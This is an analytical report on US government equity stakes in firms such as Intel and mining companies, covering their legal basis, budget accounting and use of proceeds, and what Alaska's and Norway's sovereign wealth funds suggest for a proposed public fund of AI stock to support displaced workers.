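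In June 2026 USA Rare Earth agreed to give the government 16.1 million shares and 17.6 million warrants in return for access to up to $277 million in Commerce Department funding and up to $1.3 billion in loans. Separately, the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) had financed a Brazilian mine that USA Rare Earth was buying, on terms that could give the DFC a stake in USA Rare Earth. Two agencies could then own parts of one company under different contracts, and it isn't clear which of them would decide how to vote the shares or when to sell them.

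Other episodes do not fit the strategic explanation well. Stoll reports that the administration briefly considered taking a controlling stake in Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt low-cost carrier with no obvious role in the supply of chips or minerals. According to the Washington Examiner's *List* (2025) of the administration's interventions in business, officials justified some on national security grounds and others as a way to get better terms of trade.

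The deals are probably best understood as separate bargains with a shared purpose. The Defense Department has begun to manage its own investments more systematically, through a unit of experienced financiers that it set up in spring 2026, but that unit can't set rules for other agencies. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, called the Intel stake "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", but the government still has no rules for such a fund.

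CSIS warns that officials could push a company into decisions that suit politicians better than shareholders, and that a government which owns part of one company may not regulate its competitors fairly. In the Intel deal, the government promised to vote with the board, which makes it harder for officials to interfere through shareholder votes. But the government still gains when Intel's rivals do badly, so the promise doesn't reduce the risk of unfair regulation.

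Government stakes also raise concerns about favoritism. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that Trump decides company by company on contracts, tariffs, export licenses and now equity stakes, which gives executives a reason to donate money in the hope of better treatment. Roytburg also reported that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, though she noted that nobody had alleged insider trading and that the White House says his children manage his assets through a trust. A president who personally owns shares in a company his government partly owns still has a conflict of interest that an independent fund manager would not be allowed to have.

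Klaassen's main complaint is that Washington has no exit strategy. When the government rescued General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, it took 60.8% of the company and sold its last shares in December 2013, at a net loss of $10.5 billion. CSIS still counts the car industry rescue as highly successful. It can be a success despite the loss because the government meant to prevent a collapse and was prepared to lose money. The current deals have no comparable point at which an emergency ends and the government should sell.

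*The Shareholder State* argues that the current holdings should be judged by whether they secure essential supplies at a reasonable cost, and accepts that some will fail. That test is sensible for a magnet factory, but it leads agencies towards companies that private investors consider too risky. A fund that had to pay displaced workers every year would need to judge its investments differently and favour companies likely to make money.

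### Companies that develop AI models

As of early December 2026, no announced deal gives the federal government a stake in a company that develops leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In November, Klaassen named chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy as the industries involved. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations described a stake in OpenAI only as a possibility.

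The deals closest to owning AI stock are with companies that supply the AI industry. They include Intel, which makes chips, and the seven companies with letters of intent from the summer of 2026, among them the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and the startup Extropic. These companies could do well when spending on AI is high, but they don't own the models that might replace workers. If AI developers kept most of the profits and pushed down the prices they paid for chips, the government would receive little of the gain through these stakes.

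The existing deals are also a weak guide to how the government could obtain shares in AI developers. Intel wanted its grants, the mining companies needed capital, and Nippon Steel needed permission for a takeover. The leading AI developers can raise enormous sums privately, so public money would not persuade them to give up much of their stock. The government's stakes in the Intel and MP Materials deals were at most 15%, far below the 50% in Sanders's bill, and both companies agreed to the deals, though Intel did so reluctantly.

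The government also has leverage over technology companies in which it owns no stake. It allows Nvidia and AMD, which design many of the chips that AI developers use, to sell certain chips to China in return for part of the revenue.

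## Rules on the money from the stakes

Section 3302 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2022), which lawyers call the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, requires anyone who receives money for the government, from any source, to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable without deducting anything for costs. The rule applies to an official who receives a share of Nvidia's revenue, a dividend from a mining company or a payment for Intel shares. Schena is right that no rule directs income from the stakes to people harmed by AI, because the income must go to the Treasury but is not reserved for any particular purpose.

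### The path of one dollar

If Intel resumed its dividend, the Commerce Department would receive the government's share, because Intel's filings list the department as the shareholder. Commerce officials could not lend, use or exchange the money, so they could not buy more shares with it. They would normally have three days to deposit it, and an official who failed to do so could lose their job.

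The dollar would join most tax revenue in the Treasury's general fund, the government's main account, and nobody could tell it apart from the other money there. The Constitution forbids withdrawals from the Treasury without an appropriation, so Congress would have to pass a law before any agency could spend the dollar. If Congress did nothing, the government would borrow a dollar less, since it runs a deficit.

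The proceeds of a sale would also go to the Treasury. If Commerce had sold an Intel share at the early November price of $56.28, the whole amount would have gone there, including the $20.47 that the government originally paid, and Commerce could not have reinvested any of it. The law covers money, so it does not apply to a gain in the share's value until someone sells the share.

Section 3302 names one exception, for debt collection, which doesn't apply to dividends. Congress can create others by law. An agency may keep what it receives only if it has specific authority, according to *How to Analyze Miscellaneous Receipts and Gifts in Federal Appropriations*, a Graduate School USA lesson for federal finance staff. Arnab Datta of the think tank Employ America is more cautious about shares, writing in *Evaluating a new tool* only that investment returns "could" fall under the rule. No agency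 has yet had to test the rule with a large sale from the new portfolio.

The government's development bank, the DFC, may be a partial exception. In December 2025 Congress authorized a $5 billion revolving fund for its equity investments, the investor newsletter moeonmargin reported. Money that returns to a revolving fund normally stays available for the same activity, so income from one mine could help pay for a stake in another. Schena's statement that the income has no use defined in advance would then be slightly too broad, although reinvesting in mines would not help laid-off programmers.

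Few of the stakes produce regular cash. The Westinghouse deal is more promising than most because it entitles the government to 20% of the company's cash distributions, but only once these exceed $17.5 billion. For now, the most direct payment from the AI industry is the part of Nvidia's and AMD's China revenue that CSIS describes.

### Legal authority, agency by agency

The government can count on proceeds only if it owns the shares lawfully. Roytburg found that just one agency, the DFC, has clear authority from Congress to hold them, and Datta agrees. The other agencies rely on laws that Congress wrote for grants, loans, purchases or reviews of foreign takeovers.

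| Agency or body | Likely legal basis | Explicit power to own shares? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFC | BUILD Act of 2018, expanded in 2025 | Yes | Congress designed it for projects abroad |
| Commerce | CHIPS Act power to attach conditions to grants | No | Conditions on a grant may not extend to ownership |
| Defense | Defense Production Act and Industrial Base Fund | No | Congress declined to add the power |
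| Energy | Duty to protect taxpayers when it lends | No | Supports warrants attached to loans better than share purchases |
| Foreign investment committee (U.S. Steel) | Power to impose conditions on foreign takeovers | No | Some vetoes have little to do with national security |

The DFC has invested in nearly 70 funds, companies and projects, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy*. Congress recently let it invest in richer countries too. The newsletter moeonmargin reports that the new law also extended the DFC's authority to some domestic projects and raised its overall investment ceiling from $60 billion to $205 billion. The newsletter subtracts the $23.9 billion of deals made by May 2026 and concludes that Washington has $181 billion left to spend on shares. That conclusion is wrong because the ceiling also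 covers the DFC's loans and insurance, and because most of the $23.9 billion came from other agencies.

Congress expanded the DFC in Public Law 119-60, the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2026. Press (2026) recounts in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that the White House budget office had asked for language in the same bill that would let the Defense Department buy shares, but Congress left it out. The law also lists the ways the department may spend its Industrial Base Fund, a multibillion-dollar pool for military suppliers, and buying shares is not among them. Congress had presumably considered whether to let the department invest this way, since it gave the DFC more room to invest in the same law. The department announced its $1 billion investment in L3Harris's missile business the month after the law was enacted.

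Press, a Harvard law student, thinks the Defense Department's stakes are probably unlawful. He considers two possible defenses:

- Under the Defense Production Act, the president may "make provision" for buying industrial resources, a term that includes services. The department could argue that a company raising money by selling shares is providing such a service. But the president must first certify a shortage and notify Congress, and spending above $50 million needs prior approval from Congress unless the president waives the rule. Press found no such notice, and the government has disclosed no waiver.
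- In 2025 Congress gave the Industrial Base Fund more than $8 billion, partly for "investments" in minerals and rocket motors. Buying shares is the most ordinary kind of investment. But courts usually read a spending law in light of the law that set up the program, and that law now has its own list.

Press also writes that all of the department's purchases exceeded $50 million. At least one seems to have been smaller, since moeonmargin puts the price of the Trilogy Metals stake at $35.6 million. This apparent error doesn't affect the larger deals.

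Datta is more generous and calls it defensible for agencies to infer the power from existing laws. He quotes the trade lawyer Peter Harrell, who thinks the executive branch may well be able to act unless Congress intervenes. Press has the stronger argument on the Industrial Base Fund, because a reading of the law that was possible in mid-2025 became much harder to defend after Congress wrote its list.

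At a Senate hearing, Assistant Secretary Michael Cadenazzi said that the department's lawyers had worked on legal justifications for Congress but would not say when senators would get them. In September, a person familiar with the process told Semafor that Congress had already signaled to the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which finances military suppliers, that the office had no authority to seek equity stakes (Mueller (2026), in *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power*). Congress did this by declining to pass the office's proposals, which is weaker than a ban because courts are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that Congress did not pass.

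Commerce has a similar problem with Intel. Neither it nor Intel explicitly stated the legal basis for turning grants into shares, according to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America’s new industrial equity deals*. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* attributes to Commerce the argument that its discretion over grants lets it demand shares in return. Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void, or voidable." The shareholder lawsuit due for a hearing on December 10, 2026 could be an early test. If the government lost the Intel shares, it would lose by far its most valuable source of possible proceeds.

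The Energy Department has a stronger legal basis for its stake in Lithium Americas. It received warrants when it agreed to defer $182 million in loan payments, and it had taken warrants from borrowers before. The golden share in U.S. Steel also has a fairly solid legal basis, because Congress lets the foreign investment committee impose conditions on a takeover. Datta questions how far that power extends, since a veto over moving jobs has little to do with national security.

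Most of these doubts may never reach a court. A company that has just received public money has little reason to sue, and outsiders usually can't show that a deal harmed them. Press suggests that competitors of companies that sell to the Pentagon might sue. They can already challenge a contract award, and they could argue that the Pentagon cannot judge bids fairly when it owns part of one bidder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* says that earlier governments used these laws for grants and loans, never to become shareholders.

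### How the budget records a stake

Federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as money spent. Roytburg, citing William Henagan of the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the rules provide few ways to record returns, so no budget document showed the rise in the Intel stake's value. In the budget, the stake looks much like the grants it replaced.

The budget treats loans differently from share purchases. Before the Federal Credit Reform Act took effect in fiscal 1992, it counted a loan as spending when the money went out. Now an agency needs an appropriation only for the loss it expects, and it borrows the rest from the Treasury. An agency with a $100 million appropriation can lend $1 billion if it expects to lose 10% on its loans, but it can buy only $100 million worth of shares, even if it expects to get all the money back.

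This pushes agencies towards loans when shares would suit the project better. The DFC, which receives about $1 billion a year, has used equity less every year since 2022, and the Council on Foreign Relations paper attributes this to the accounting. It proposes counting 85% of the price of shares as spending during a program's first four years, and as little as 65% later if the program has recovered enough of its money. An appropriation of $1 billion would then buy about $1.2 billion of shares at first and up to $1.5 billion later.

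The change would need a new law, and it would help agencies more than the public. The method avoids valuing the shares because, the paper argues, regular valuations would be an accounting nightmare, so the rise and fall of Intel's shares would still not be recorded anywhere. The right formula is also hard to find. Employ America's *Accounting for Industrial Policy*, which criticizes the same budget rule, is a corrected version of a report the think tank had to retract, partly over how to calculate the subsidy in an equity investment.

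There is a decent argument for keeping paper gains out of the budget. If they had counted as income, officials could have claimed a $52 billion gain on Intel in June 2026 and spent it before most of it vanished. But under the present rules, a sale would count as income in the year it happened, however long ago the gain arose, so an administration that wanted a smaller deficit before an election would have a reason to sell. A separate public ledger, updated at market prices, would show what the stakes are worth without tempting anyone to spend the gains. Any fund that pays out a percentage of its value each year would need such a ledger.

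The DFC comes closest to this today. It told Roytburg that it records its equity positions as investment assets. A Treasury spokesperson said that agencies report their holdings "in different ways", depending on the law behind each stake.

### The rescues of 2008

Congress did write a rule on proceeds the last time the government bought company shares on a large scale. In October 2008 the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which rescued banks and later car companies. The act required the Treasury to pay the proceeds from selling the program's assets and warrants into the general fund to reduce the public debt. In 2010 Congress cut the program to $475 billion and stopped the Treasury from using repaid money for new rescues.

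That rule set out what the money was for as well as where it went, but stating the purpose added little, because a dollar paid into the general fund reduces borrowing anyway unless Congress also decides to spend more. The 2010 change probably had a greater effect, because it kept a temporary rescue from becoming a permanent investment fund.

The Treasury put $49.5 billion into General Motors and recovered about $39 billion, a loss of $10.5 billion. Under the rule, the $39 billion went to the general fund, and Congress set none of it aside for car workers who had lost their jobs. Taxpayers in general bore the loss. If a fund for displaced workers had owned the same stake, it would have lost 21% of its investment when many of those workers needed help.

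Congress had also required the Treasury to obtain warrants or similar instruments from the companies it assisted, so that taxpayers would share in any recovery. This approach had worked on a smaller scale with Chrysler. According to Datta, the company repaid its government-backed loans seven years early, and the warrants from its 1980 rescue earned the government about $300 million. He also recommends TARP's method of selling shares. The Treasury kept control of the main decisions but hired private asset managers to make the sales, which kept day-to-day politics out of the timing.

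TARP had far more supervision than the current stakes. It had a special inspector general who reported to Congress every quarter, a congressional oversight panel, and regular audits by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal spending for Congress. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers were not being told what recipients did with the money. Roytburg found no comparable supervision of the new portfolio, though it is much smaller than TARP was and may not need three oversight bodies.

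### Bills and audits since 2025

The most important bill is the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The Cato Institute (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a section that would give the Office of Strategic Capital explicit power to buy shares and would create a Defense Equity Investment Account in the Treasury. According to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026), the office could invest up to $500 million at a time in producers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, but could not take more than half of a company.

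The committee also wanted an oversight board and regular briefings for Congress (Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*), and it would stop the department from using the Industrial Base Fund to buy shares. The Pentagon would have to follow more rules, but its disputed power to invest would become clear, so it could keep investing without fear of a lawsuit. Cato sees the same text as Congress writing a "power grab" into law, which is also a fair description.

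A separate account could also affect how the proceeds are used. If money from share sales went back into the account, the Pentagon could invest the profit from one company in the next. If the money went to the general fund, Congress would decide each time how to use it. Neither arrangement would help people who lost work to AI, since the account exists to strengthen military supply.

Press describes the provision as "Senate-enacted", but according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), it was still the committee's version in mid-October. Free-market groups were still campaigning against it on November 13, according to *Free-Market Conservatives Are Sounding the Alarm on a Little-Noticed Defense Bill Provision* (Bolt, 2026). They oppose it partly because of how Washington built the portfolio. The Cato Institute's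 *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* criticizes Washington for doing so without a vote of Congress.

*A Strategic Investor* (Moyer, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, recommends that Congress receive the price paid for the Pentagon's stakes, their current value, an explanation of how officials valued them, and a measure of how much money is concentrated in a few companies. Moyer, who works at a defense industry association, uses the DFC as a model because it must notify Congress before deals above $20 million and has its own inspector general. The Office of Strategic Capital already has to submit an annual report, so some of this information could simply be added to it.

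All of these measures would apply to only one department, and not to Commerce, which made more than half of the deals. The administration's plan for a sovereign wealth fund could have covered every agency, but the White House set it aside in 2025. Sanders's bill would create a fund with its own payout rule, but only for stock it took from AI companies. By early December 2026, no law had created a government-wide ledger, a common fund for the stakes or a general rule on how to spend their income.

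### Whether to earmark the money

Congress could pay to help people who lose work to AI out of the ordinary budget, so earmarking money from the stakes is justified only if it offers something that an ordinary spending bill can't.

The main advantage of an earmark is that the money would still be there later. Suppose the government sold its Intel shares for $24 billion in 2027 and large-scale displacement began in 2032. A fund with standing authority to pay could start at once. Without an earmark, the $24 billion would have reduced borrowing. The government could in principle borrow it again, but supporters would have to win a vote for a new program in the middle of a crisis, against every other demand on the budget.

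An earmark would also fit Sanders's argument that the public should share in wealth it helped to create. Support for that view is growing in both parties, according to the Council on Foreign Relations budget paper. People are unlikely to feel they have received anything when a dividend reduces federal borrowing by a fraction of a percent.

However, earmarking money for a purpose doesn't always increase total spending on it. If a fund paid $2 billion a year for retraining and Congress cut its existing retraining programs by $2 billion, workers would gain nothing. The fund's income would also be as unpredictable as share prices.

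Holding shares has a cost too, because the government could sell them and reduce its debt. At an interest rate of 4%, $24 billion of debt costs nearly $1 billion a year. Shares may well return more than that on average. One objection, set out in an older Congressional Budget Office paper on government investment in private securities, is that the extra return is largely payment for risk, which taxpayers would bear. Supporters reply that public ownership would give the many households that own no shares access to those returns.

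Using the existing stakes to fund programs could also conflict with their strategic purpose. Datta argues that a strategic investment should end once it has achieved its purpose, and that managing such investments is different from running a sovereign wealth fund. If retraining programs depended on the Intel stake, officials would have a reason to hold it long after Intel needed the support. They might also be more lenient with the company. Datta gives the example of a future Intel chip that the government ought to keep out of China, even though exporting it would raise the value of the government's shares.

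These objections make earmarking income from the current portfolio look like a poor idea. They are weaker for a fund created to share the gains from AI, which would have no mines to protect and no need to sell once a factory was running. But such a fund would need two legal permissions, one to keep its income apart from the general fund and another to spend it. The Land and Water Conservation Fund, which receives money from offshore oil and gas, had only the first for most of its history. Congress decided each year how much to release for parks and public land, and over several decades it released less than half of what the fund was owed. In 2020, Congress made $900 million a year available automatically.

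## How existing sovereign wealth funds work

Alaska's Permanent Fund has the first of these permissions outright but gets the second only one year at a time. The state constitution sends the fund's income to the general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", and the legislature has passed a law that keeps the income in a separate account. Lawmakers still vote every year on how much to withdraw from that account and how much of the withdrawal goes to residents.

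### What Alaska saves

Alaska's voters created the state's Permanent Fund in 1976, after legislators had quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million from North Slope oil. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, recount this history and say one purpose of the fund was to limit what politicians could spend.

Alaska's constitution requires the state to deposit at least 25% of its mineral royalties and similar income, and a statute raises the share to 50% for leases issued after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Schena writes that the fund has accumulated "oil revenue surpluses", which isn't quite right, because the state sets aside this share before spending the rest, even when its budget is in deficit. If the rule covered only surpluses, legislators could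 avoid making deposits by spending more.

The Alaska Permanent Fund consists of principal, which the state may invest but never spend, and an earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote. Dividends, interest and profits from sales go into the reserve. At the end of June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). About $73.8 billion was principal and $18.1 billion was in the reserve, counting gains on investments that the fund had not yet sold.

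New oil money now adds little to the fund. Royalty deposits came to $535 million in the year to June 2026, about 0.6% of the fund's value, compared with 12.2% in 1982. Most of the growth has come from investment. By the end of 2025 the fund had earned $114.5 billion in total, of which the state had paid out $51.4 billion and kept $63.1 billion.

The principal can still lose purchasing power without being spent, though. Realized profits go to the reserve, so the principal falls behind inflation unless the legislature moves money back. The legislature made no such transfer for the 2026 fiscal year, when keeping up with inflation would have taken an estimated $1.5 billion.

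### What Alaska takes out

Since the 2019 fiscal year the state has taken a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year. The limit is 5% of the average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. For fiscal 2027 that means the five years from 2021 to 2025, in billions of dollars:

5% × (81.5 + 75.9 + 77.6 + 80.0 + 84.7) / 5 ≈ 4.0

The fund has grown since then, so $4.0 billion is only about 4.3% of its value in June 2026. The state draws money from the fund every year, not only when oil prices fall, and the draw now provides about two-thirds of general fund revenue. Schena describes the fund as a buffer for times when oil prices fall, and it does help then.

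Averaging keeps the payments steady but puts the fund at some risk. If a fund worth $80 billion for years suddenly fell to $40 billion, the next draw under Alaska's formula would still be $4 billion, or 10% of what was left, because the formula skips the latest year. The draw after that would be $3.6 billion. A fund with varied investments rarely loses half its value, but the government's Intel stake lost more than that between June and November 2026. After a similar fall, a fund of AI shares that used Alaska's formula would have to sell a lot of stock at low prices.

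Alaska's rule also limits the state to drawing what is in the reserve, which grows when the fund receives cash or sells something at a profit. This limit would matter even more for AI stock. A fund that held only growth stocks paying no dividends, and never sold any, could double in value and have no new income to distribute. The Alaska fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment to merge the two accounts, which would remove this problem and limit spending from the whole fund to a set annual draw.

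### From a formula to a budget fight

The fund did not originally pay a dividend. Governor Jay Hammond wanted one because residents who received money from the fund would have a reason to defend it, according to *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2023). A 1980 law promised each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 1982, and the legislature replaced it with equal payments, the first of which was $1,000 (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *Historical Timeline*).

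A formula then set the amount for more than 30 years, so nobody had to negotiate it. Roughly half of the fund's average realized income over five years went to dividends, which the state divided equally among eligible residents, including children. (Schena says recipients must be at least a year old, but the requirement is a year of residence.)

That ended when oil revenue collapsed. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the state could not pay dividends under the formula without an appropriation. The Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains that the legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017. Lawmakers ignore the formula, although it is still in state law.

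Alaska Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a 2025 dividend of about $3,900 per person, and lawmakers approved $1,000, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The approved dividend was expected to cost $685.3 million, or 18% of the $3.8 billion drawn from the fund that year, and the rest went to the state budget. Dunleavy's proposal would have used about 70% of the draw for dividends.

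The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. That period includes very few elections, and high oil prices also helped raise the 2022 dividend. In 2026, another election year, the dividend stayed at $1,000, and the total was larger only because of a separate energy payment.

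Schena's three figures for Alaska hold up against official ones, with a qualification on the payments.

| Schena's figure | Official figure | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| $91 billion fund | $91.9 billion in June 2026 | None |
| More than $3,200 per person in 2022 | $3,284 | Includes $662 for energy costs |
| $1,200 for 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 for energy costs |

The 2022 total comes from the Alaska Governor's Office's *2022 Permanent Fund Dividend Hits a Record $3,284.00* (2022), and Fortune (2022) gives the split. The 2026 figure is from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Unlike the dividend, neither energy payment was a return on the fund's investments. Sabbatini (2026) reports in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that the extra $200 came from oil revenue that rose because of the Iran war.

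The 2022 payment was also a record only before adjusting for inflation. In 2016 dollars, it was worth about $2,700, while Bibler and colleagues put the 2008 payment, which also included a one-off energy rebate, at $3,644. After inflation, the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest up to then. The 2026 dividend, excluding the energy money, was also $1,000 and so was worth even less.

Alaskans have proposed two remedies. The trustees' amendment would cap total withdrawals but let lawmakers decide how to divide the money. Dunleavy wanted to put a dividend formula in the constitution to end what the Alaska Governor's Office (2022) called "an arbitrary political process". The founders of a public AI fund would face the same choice if they wanted it to support both displaced workers and everyone else. A cap on withdrawals would not stop Congress from moving money from one group to the other.

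### Whether the dividend discourages work

A common worry about paying everyone is that people will work less. Alaska is the best place to test this because it has paid nearly all its residents for over 40 years. But since nearly everyone gets the money, researchers have no similar group of Alaskans without it to compare them with.

Jones and Marinescu dealt with this by building a "synthetic Alaska", an average of other states weighted to match Alaska on employment, age, sex, education and industry from 1977 to 1981, before the first dividend. For employment, the mix was Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If employment in Alaska then fell below the synthetic one after 1982, the dividend would be a likely cause.

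The share of Alaskans in work didn't fall relative to the synthetic state. From 1982 to 2014 it averaged 0.1 percentage points higher, while the share working part time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%. To see how often chance alone would produce such gaps, Jones and Marinescu repeated the exercise 1,836 times, pretending that other states or other years had introduced a dividend. About 94% of these trials gave a larger employment effect than Alaska's, but only 2% gave a larger effect on part-time work.

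"No effect on employment" slightly overstates the result, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3. Jones and Marinescu calculate from a study of Swedish lottery winners that extra income alone should have reduced employment by 1.7 points. From other research, they calculate that spending the dividend should have created enough jobs to add back 1.0 point. Both the 1.7-point fall and the net fall of 0.7 points are well inside their interval.

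Bibler and colleagues object to the long-run comparison. The first dividend came five years after the Trans-Alaska Pipeline was completed and two years after the state abolished its income tax, whose top rate was 14.5%. Ending that tax may have encouraged people to work, which could hide a negative effect of the dividend.

They instead used data from 1994 to 2017 to compare the months after larger and smaller dividends. An extra $1,000 per person reduced the hours of employed women by about 1.25 a week, with the largest drop among women under 30 and those with young children. Men became 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a job, probably because people spent their dividends at local businesses. Overall, the amount of work fell by about 0.8% over a year.

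In *Guaranteed non-labor income and labor supply*, Feinberg and Kuehn (2018) found a larger effect. Their estimates imply that a 10% larger dividend reduces work by 0.9% to 1.8%, depending on the group. Bibler and colleagues point out that these results depend on differences in family size, which can affect how much people work for other reasons. The design also compares Alaskans with one another, so it doesn't capture any jobs dividend spending creates statewide.

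More recent work is mixed. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) shows that the method behind synthetic Alaska is sensitive to choices that look harmless, such as which age or industry group to leave out of the matching. In a made-up example, that choice changes the importance of an unrelated variable from 25% to 46%. Jones and Marinescu's result is therefore probably more uncertain than their interval suggests.

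Pala (2025), in *Control VAR*, studied how changes in the size of more than 30 Alaska dividends affected employment. After removing the employment patterns Alaska shared with other states, Pala found that larger dividends led to no fall in employment and a rise in leisure and hospitality jobs. Alaska's data alone seem to show a fall because the state's biggest payments followed stock market booms and came just before the recessions of 2001 and 2008, when employment also fell in states that paid no dividend.

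A payment of $1,000 to $3,000 a year does not seem to make people leave work in large numbers, though some women cut their hours. The evidence from Alaska is little help in predicting the effects of a payment big enough to live on. It also doesn't cover the effects that taking shares from companies could have on investment and jobs, because Alaska pays its dividend from oil wealth.

### Norway's fund

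Norway pays no dividend to its citizens. Its fund supports the state budget, and with it what Prospect calls "a lavish welfare state".

Norway's government puts its net oil revenue into the fund and may spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians set the expected return at 4% a year when they adopted this rule in 2001, and lowered it to 3% in 2017. For a $2 trillion fund, 3% is $60 billion. If the fund earns 3% above inflation, the government can spend that much every year without shrinking the fund in real terms.

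Norway's rule applies over several years, so the government can take more from the fund in a recession and less in a boom. The rule is a political commitment that parliament could drop by an ordinary vote, but the main parties have mostly kept to it. Alaska's legislature stopped following a formula that was written into law. Agreement between the parties seems to matter more than the legal form, which is discouraging for a US fund.

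The investment rules are just as strict. Norges Bank, the central bank, runs the fund within limits set by the Ministry of Finance. It invests only outside Norway, in thousands of companies, and may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any of them. Even so, the fund owns more than 2% of all European shares. Schena wrote in his 2025 commentary that such funds often invest abroad to spread their risk and to avoid the inflation that a large inflow of money could cause at home.

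Investing abroad also keeps the fund out of domestic politics. A Norwegian minister can't use it to rescue a local shipyard, and doesn't have to regulate Norwegian companies whose shares the fund owns. But the state still depends on the oil industry that supplies the fund's money. Prospect notes that Norway still issues licenses for oil and gas projects in the Arctic and has promised to "not dismantle but develop" the industry. Because most of the leading AI companies are American, a US fund could be used to rescue domestic companies, and Washington would own shares in firms it regulates.

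### Funds that invest in AI

Schena writes that if the United States set up a fund to harness AI and protect workers from its harms, it would "hardly be the first country to do so". He says that Canada, the UK, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and several others have begun to introduce AI-focused sovereign wealth funds, but he doesn't name any of the funds. The best-known programs in these four countries put public money into AI to build an industry, which is a different purpose from the one he describes.

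Saudi Arabia comes closest to his description. Its Public Investment Fund, founded in 1971, set up an AI company called Humain in May 2025 to build data centers and develop models. The fund gets its money from government transfers, borrowing, its own returns and state assets, including shares in the oil company Aramco. It invests in AI as one of many industries meant to reduce the country's dependence on oil, and it pays citizens no dividend.

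South Korea launched a National Growth Fund in December 2025, with a target of 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) over five years for AI, chips, batteries and other advanced industries. Government-guaranteed bonds are to supply half the money and private finance the other half. Ordinary people can invest part of the total, but only from their own savings, so a worker who has just lost a job is unlikely to benefit much.

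The British program is far smaller than Norway's fund. In 2025 the government gave its new Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million of taxpayers' money to support British AI companies, which equals about four days of the Norwegian fund's permitted annual spending. Any return belongs to the state, and no rule requires the government to share it with citizens.

Canada's main AI commitment of 2024 was a spending program, not a sovereign wealth fund, because it doesn't build up a portfolio for the public. Ottawa promised C$2 billion for computing power that researchers and companies could use.

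Ma (2026) makes a case for the industrial approach in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*. Drawing on South Korea and Singapore, he argues that governments should turn part of the wealth from AI into long-term public capital. He wants them to reinvest the proceeds in national capabilities as well as pay dividends, so that the asset keeps growing. Reinvestment makes a fund larger later, but if the money goes back into AI, the fund becomes still more dependent on one industry, and people who lose their jobs in the meantime get less.

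### What carries over to AI stock

Alaska and Norway both started with wealth concentrated in oil and spread it across many investments. A stock transfer would give a public AI fund shares in a few companies in one industry. The fund would be in roughly the same position as Alaska before the state began investing its oil royalties, except that shares are much easier to sell than oil in the ground.

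To get the same protection, the fund would have to sell most of its AI stock and buy other things. It could do this on a fixed schedule. If it sold a tenth of its remaining AI shares each year, it would still have 59% of its original shares after five years and 35% after ten. A schedule would prevent officials from timing sales to suit an election, and selling slowly would lower the price less. But the fund would be badly exposed to a crash in the early years, and it would miss some of the gains if AI companies kept growing.

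Buying other American shares would only partly diversify the fund. Seven large technology companies with big investments in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to Prospect. In 2022 they made up just over a fifth. To be well protected from a fall in AI stocks, a fund would also need to hold foreign shares, bonds and property.

Because Alaska's fund is diversified, its returns depend little on the local economy, and it can still pay out when oil does badly. A diversified public AI fund could likewise support displaced workers even if AI companies made no money. But it would capture less of the profit if those companies became enormously valuable, and capturing that profit is the reason for taking their stock. A compromise would be to keep a minority of the fund in AI shares permanently.

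The lack of new deposits is a smaller problem. Oil states pay into their funds every year, while a stock transfer might happen only once. But Alaska's deposits are now so small compared with its investment returns that its fund could last without them if the state didn't withdraw too much.

A fixed payout rate would work well for a US AI fund too, but the percentage would have to be chosen carefully. Alaska's 5% and Norway's 3% are based on what a broad portfolio can be expected to earn, and nobody has comparable evidence for a handful of AI companies. Sanders's office valued his proposed fund at $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American, while Alaska's fund holds about $124,000 per resident and Norway's about $390,000. The proposed fund could pay each American roughly $1,000 a year at 5%, or $600 at 3%. Either payment would use up that year's payout, leaving nothing for retraining or wage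 insurance.

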